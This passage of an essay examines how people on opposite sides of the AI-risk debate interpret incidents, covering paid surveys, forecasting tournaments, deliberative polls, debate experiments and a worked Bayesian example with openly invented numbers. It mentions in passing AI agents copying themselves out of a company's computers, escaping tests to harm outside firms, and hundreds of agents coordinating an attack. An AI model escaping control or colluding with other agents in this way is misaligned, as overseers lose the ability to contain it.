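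So payment may change what people report without changing what they believe. It could also make them think harder, or guess which answer the researchers will mark as correct. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found more sincere disagreement in 2021. They also offered payments for correct answers, and much of the partisan gap remained.

After an AI incident, researchers could pay people for correct answers about published findings, such as whether OpenAI's agents copied themselves out of its computers. If people who disagree about AI risk then gave the same answers, some of their public disagreement about the facts would have been insincere. But researchers can only pay for correct answers when somebody can check them. Nobody can check today whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

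### Making forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid part of this problem by asking about events whose outcomes will soon be known. They usually score a forecast by its squared error, so someone who gives a 90 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.81 points, while someone who gives it 60 percent loses 0.36. People who make dozens of forecasts under this rule soon learn how much overconfidence hurts their scores.

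Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes argued in 2019 that taking part in forecasting tournaments also moderates people's politics. A person who has to turn "this policy will be a disaster" into a probability has to think about how the policy might not be one. Mellers and her colleagues presented evidence that participants became more moderate in their own attitudes and in the attitudes they attributed to the other side.

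People with more moderate attitudes do not necessarily agree about a particular risk. After the 2022 existential risk tournament, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the likelihood of extinction. A tournament can quickly show people that their forecasts for the next year were wrong, but it cannot do this for forecasts about the rest of the century.

### Structured discussion

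The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups with a moderator, and questions experts who disagree. Organizers survey the participants before and after. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. Compared with a group that stayed at home, the participants ended up less divided by party on policy and less hostile to the other party.

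Fishkin's weekend combined information, experts, moderators and friendly contact with opponents, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered, though the mix of people probably did. Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had earlier arranged discussions among liberals in one Colorado city and among conservatives in another, and most groups became more extreme. A governance camp that meets on its own to discuss an incident is closer to the Colorado experiment than to Fishkin's.

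Hearing both sides may help even without a conversation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about a little-known subject in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some then read a short debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite claims, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Others could question a single AI model that defended one of the claims, whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

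The debate readers were less accurate to begin with, so part of their improvement may be a return to the average. They were also about as divided afterwards as before. Two people picked at random will disagree about 48 percent of the time when 41.3 percent of people are right, and about 49 percent of the time when 57.6 percent are right. The debate moved people towards the truth, but it would have had to persuade many more of them to bring them into agreement. The questions also had known answers, which the dispute over AI risk mostly lacks.

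Researchers who work with their opponents are probably the best comparison for professionals in the governance camps. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported no updating, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favored the other side, and five said their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

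These figures are hard to interpret because the survey relied on self-reports and, of the 87 people contacted, nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Perhaps most of the results really were mixed. One referee who had overseen several collaborations thought both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. Still, two sides can't both be right that the results favored them, and biased assimilation would produce this pattern. Almost all of the scholars said they would collaborate this way again, and one advised others to write down their predictions and what they would think if a given result came in.

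### Recording expectations before an incident

Two people on opposite sides of the AI dispute could follow that advice by answering questions like those in the survey proposed for the next incident. The example below is extrapolated from the experiments above and its numbers are invented, although participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk recorded similar expectations.

Kira, who supports a treaty, thinks it 60 percent likely that an AI company will lose control of one of its systems within ten years, causing serious harm. Leo, who opposes a treaty, thinks it 10 percent likely. They agree on three possible outcomes for the coming year, and each writes down how likely every outcome is if the ten-year claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate each should hold once the outcome is known.

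| Outcome | Kira: chance if true, if false | Kira's estimate afterwards | Leo: chance if true, if false | Leo's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and harms an outside company | 30%, 10% | 82% | 30%, 10% | 25% |
| An agent escapes, but a safeguard stops it before it does harm | 40%, 40% | 60% | 30%, 45% | 7% |
| No company reports an escape | 30%, 50% | 47% | 40%, 45% | 9% |

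They should also say, before anyone does the arithmetic, how far each outcome would move them. Suppose Leo says that he would stay at 10 percent after a harmful escape and fall to 5 percent after either of the others. None of the three outcomes would make him more worried, and two would make him less worried. Like the gambler at the roulette wheel, he has made a mistake, whatever his background beliefs are. He can correct it before there is any incident to argue about.

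Now suppose the second outcome occurs. Kira says she has gone up to 75 percent, and Leo says he has gone down to 3. The gap between them has grown from 50 points to 72. According to their records, it should have grown only to 53, with Kira at 60 and Leo at 7. Their background beliefs therefore account for about 3 points of the increase, and something else accounts for the other 19.

The records also show where Kira and Leo departed from their written estimates. Kira had written that a contained escape was equally likely whether or not the claim was true, but then reacted as if it were twice as likely if the claim was true. Leo had written that it was one and a half times as likely if the claim was false, but then reacted as if it were more than three and a half times as likely.

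This doesn't yet prove that either of them is biased. The incident report may contain important details that the one-line description left out. Perhaps an engineer had installed the safeguard only the day before, and Kira can fairly say that this alarmed her. But if hundreds of people keep such records, the unexpected details should reassure treaty advocates about as often as they alarm them, because anyone who could foresee the direction should have allowed for it in their prediction. If nearly all the advocates move up by more than they predicted, and nearly all the opponents move down by more than they predicted, biased assimilation is the most likely explanation.

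Both sides could also judge the investigation before they know what it found. Some scientific journals do something similar with registered reports, which they accept based on the methods before anyone collects the data. Kira and Leo would write down whether they trust the investigators and whether they think six days on the premises is enough. Since neither would know the result yet, they would be considering the opposite without having to imagine it.

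### When the sides dispute what happened

The procedure depends on both sides agreeing which outcome occurred, but an ambiguous incident may not clearly fit any of the outcomes listed. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where it is unclear whether anyone stopped the attack, Kira could reasonably choose the first row of the table and Leo the second. Her estimate would move to 82 percent and his to 7. The gap would grow to 75 points even though each had followed their own record exactly, and all the bias could come from their choice of row.

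An outside referee could make the choice instead. If the referee thought the two descriptions equally apt, and both sides accepted this, Kira would go to about 71 percent and Leo to about 16. Both would have become more worried, and the gap would be 55 points. But referees may also disagree with one another. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a 2026 study of police investigations, researchers classified people's proposed next steps and their reasoning about new evidence. Agreement among the researchers was mostly only fair to moderate, and some answers were hard to classify because the same evidence supported one account of the crime and counted against another.

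Kira and Leo could avoid some disputes by using stricter wording, such as "an outside company confirms that an agent read its private data." Two referees would seldom disagree about whether that had happened. But a trivial intrusion would count and a frightening near miss would not, so the answer might no longer matter much to either Kira or Leo.

People who list possible outcomes in advance may also leave out the one that occurs. Few people in June 2026 would have listed an attack that hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board. The records should include "none of these" with a probability, but nobody can say in advance how much an unimagined event should change their beliefs.

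A campaigner could defeat the purpose by writing that each outcome is as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so that no outcome would change his view. His record would at least be public, and he could not honestly cite the next incident as proof that he had been right. A more sincere participant might report the number she had predicted just to appear consistent, as some of Lilley and Wheaton's participants may have done. Researchers should therefore also ask Kira and Leo about related matters, such as whether they would now trust the same company with a more capable model.
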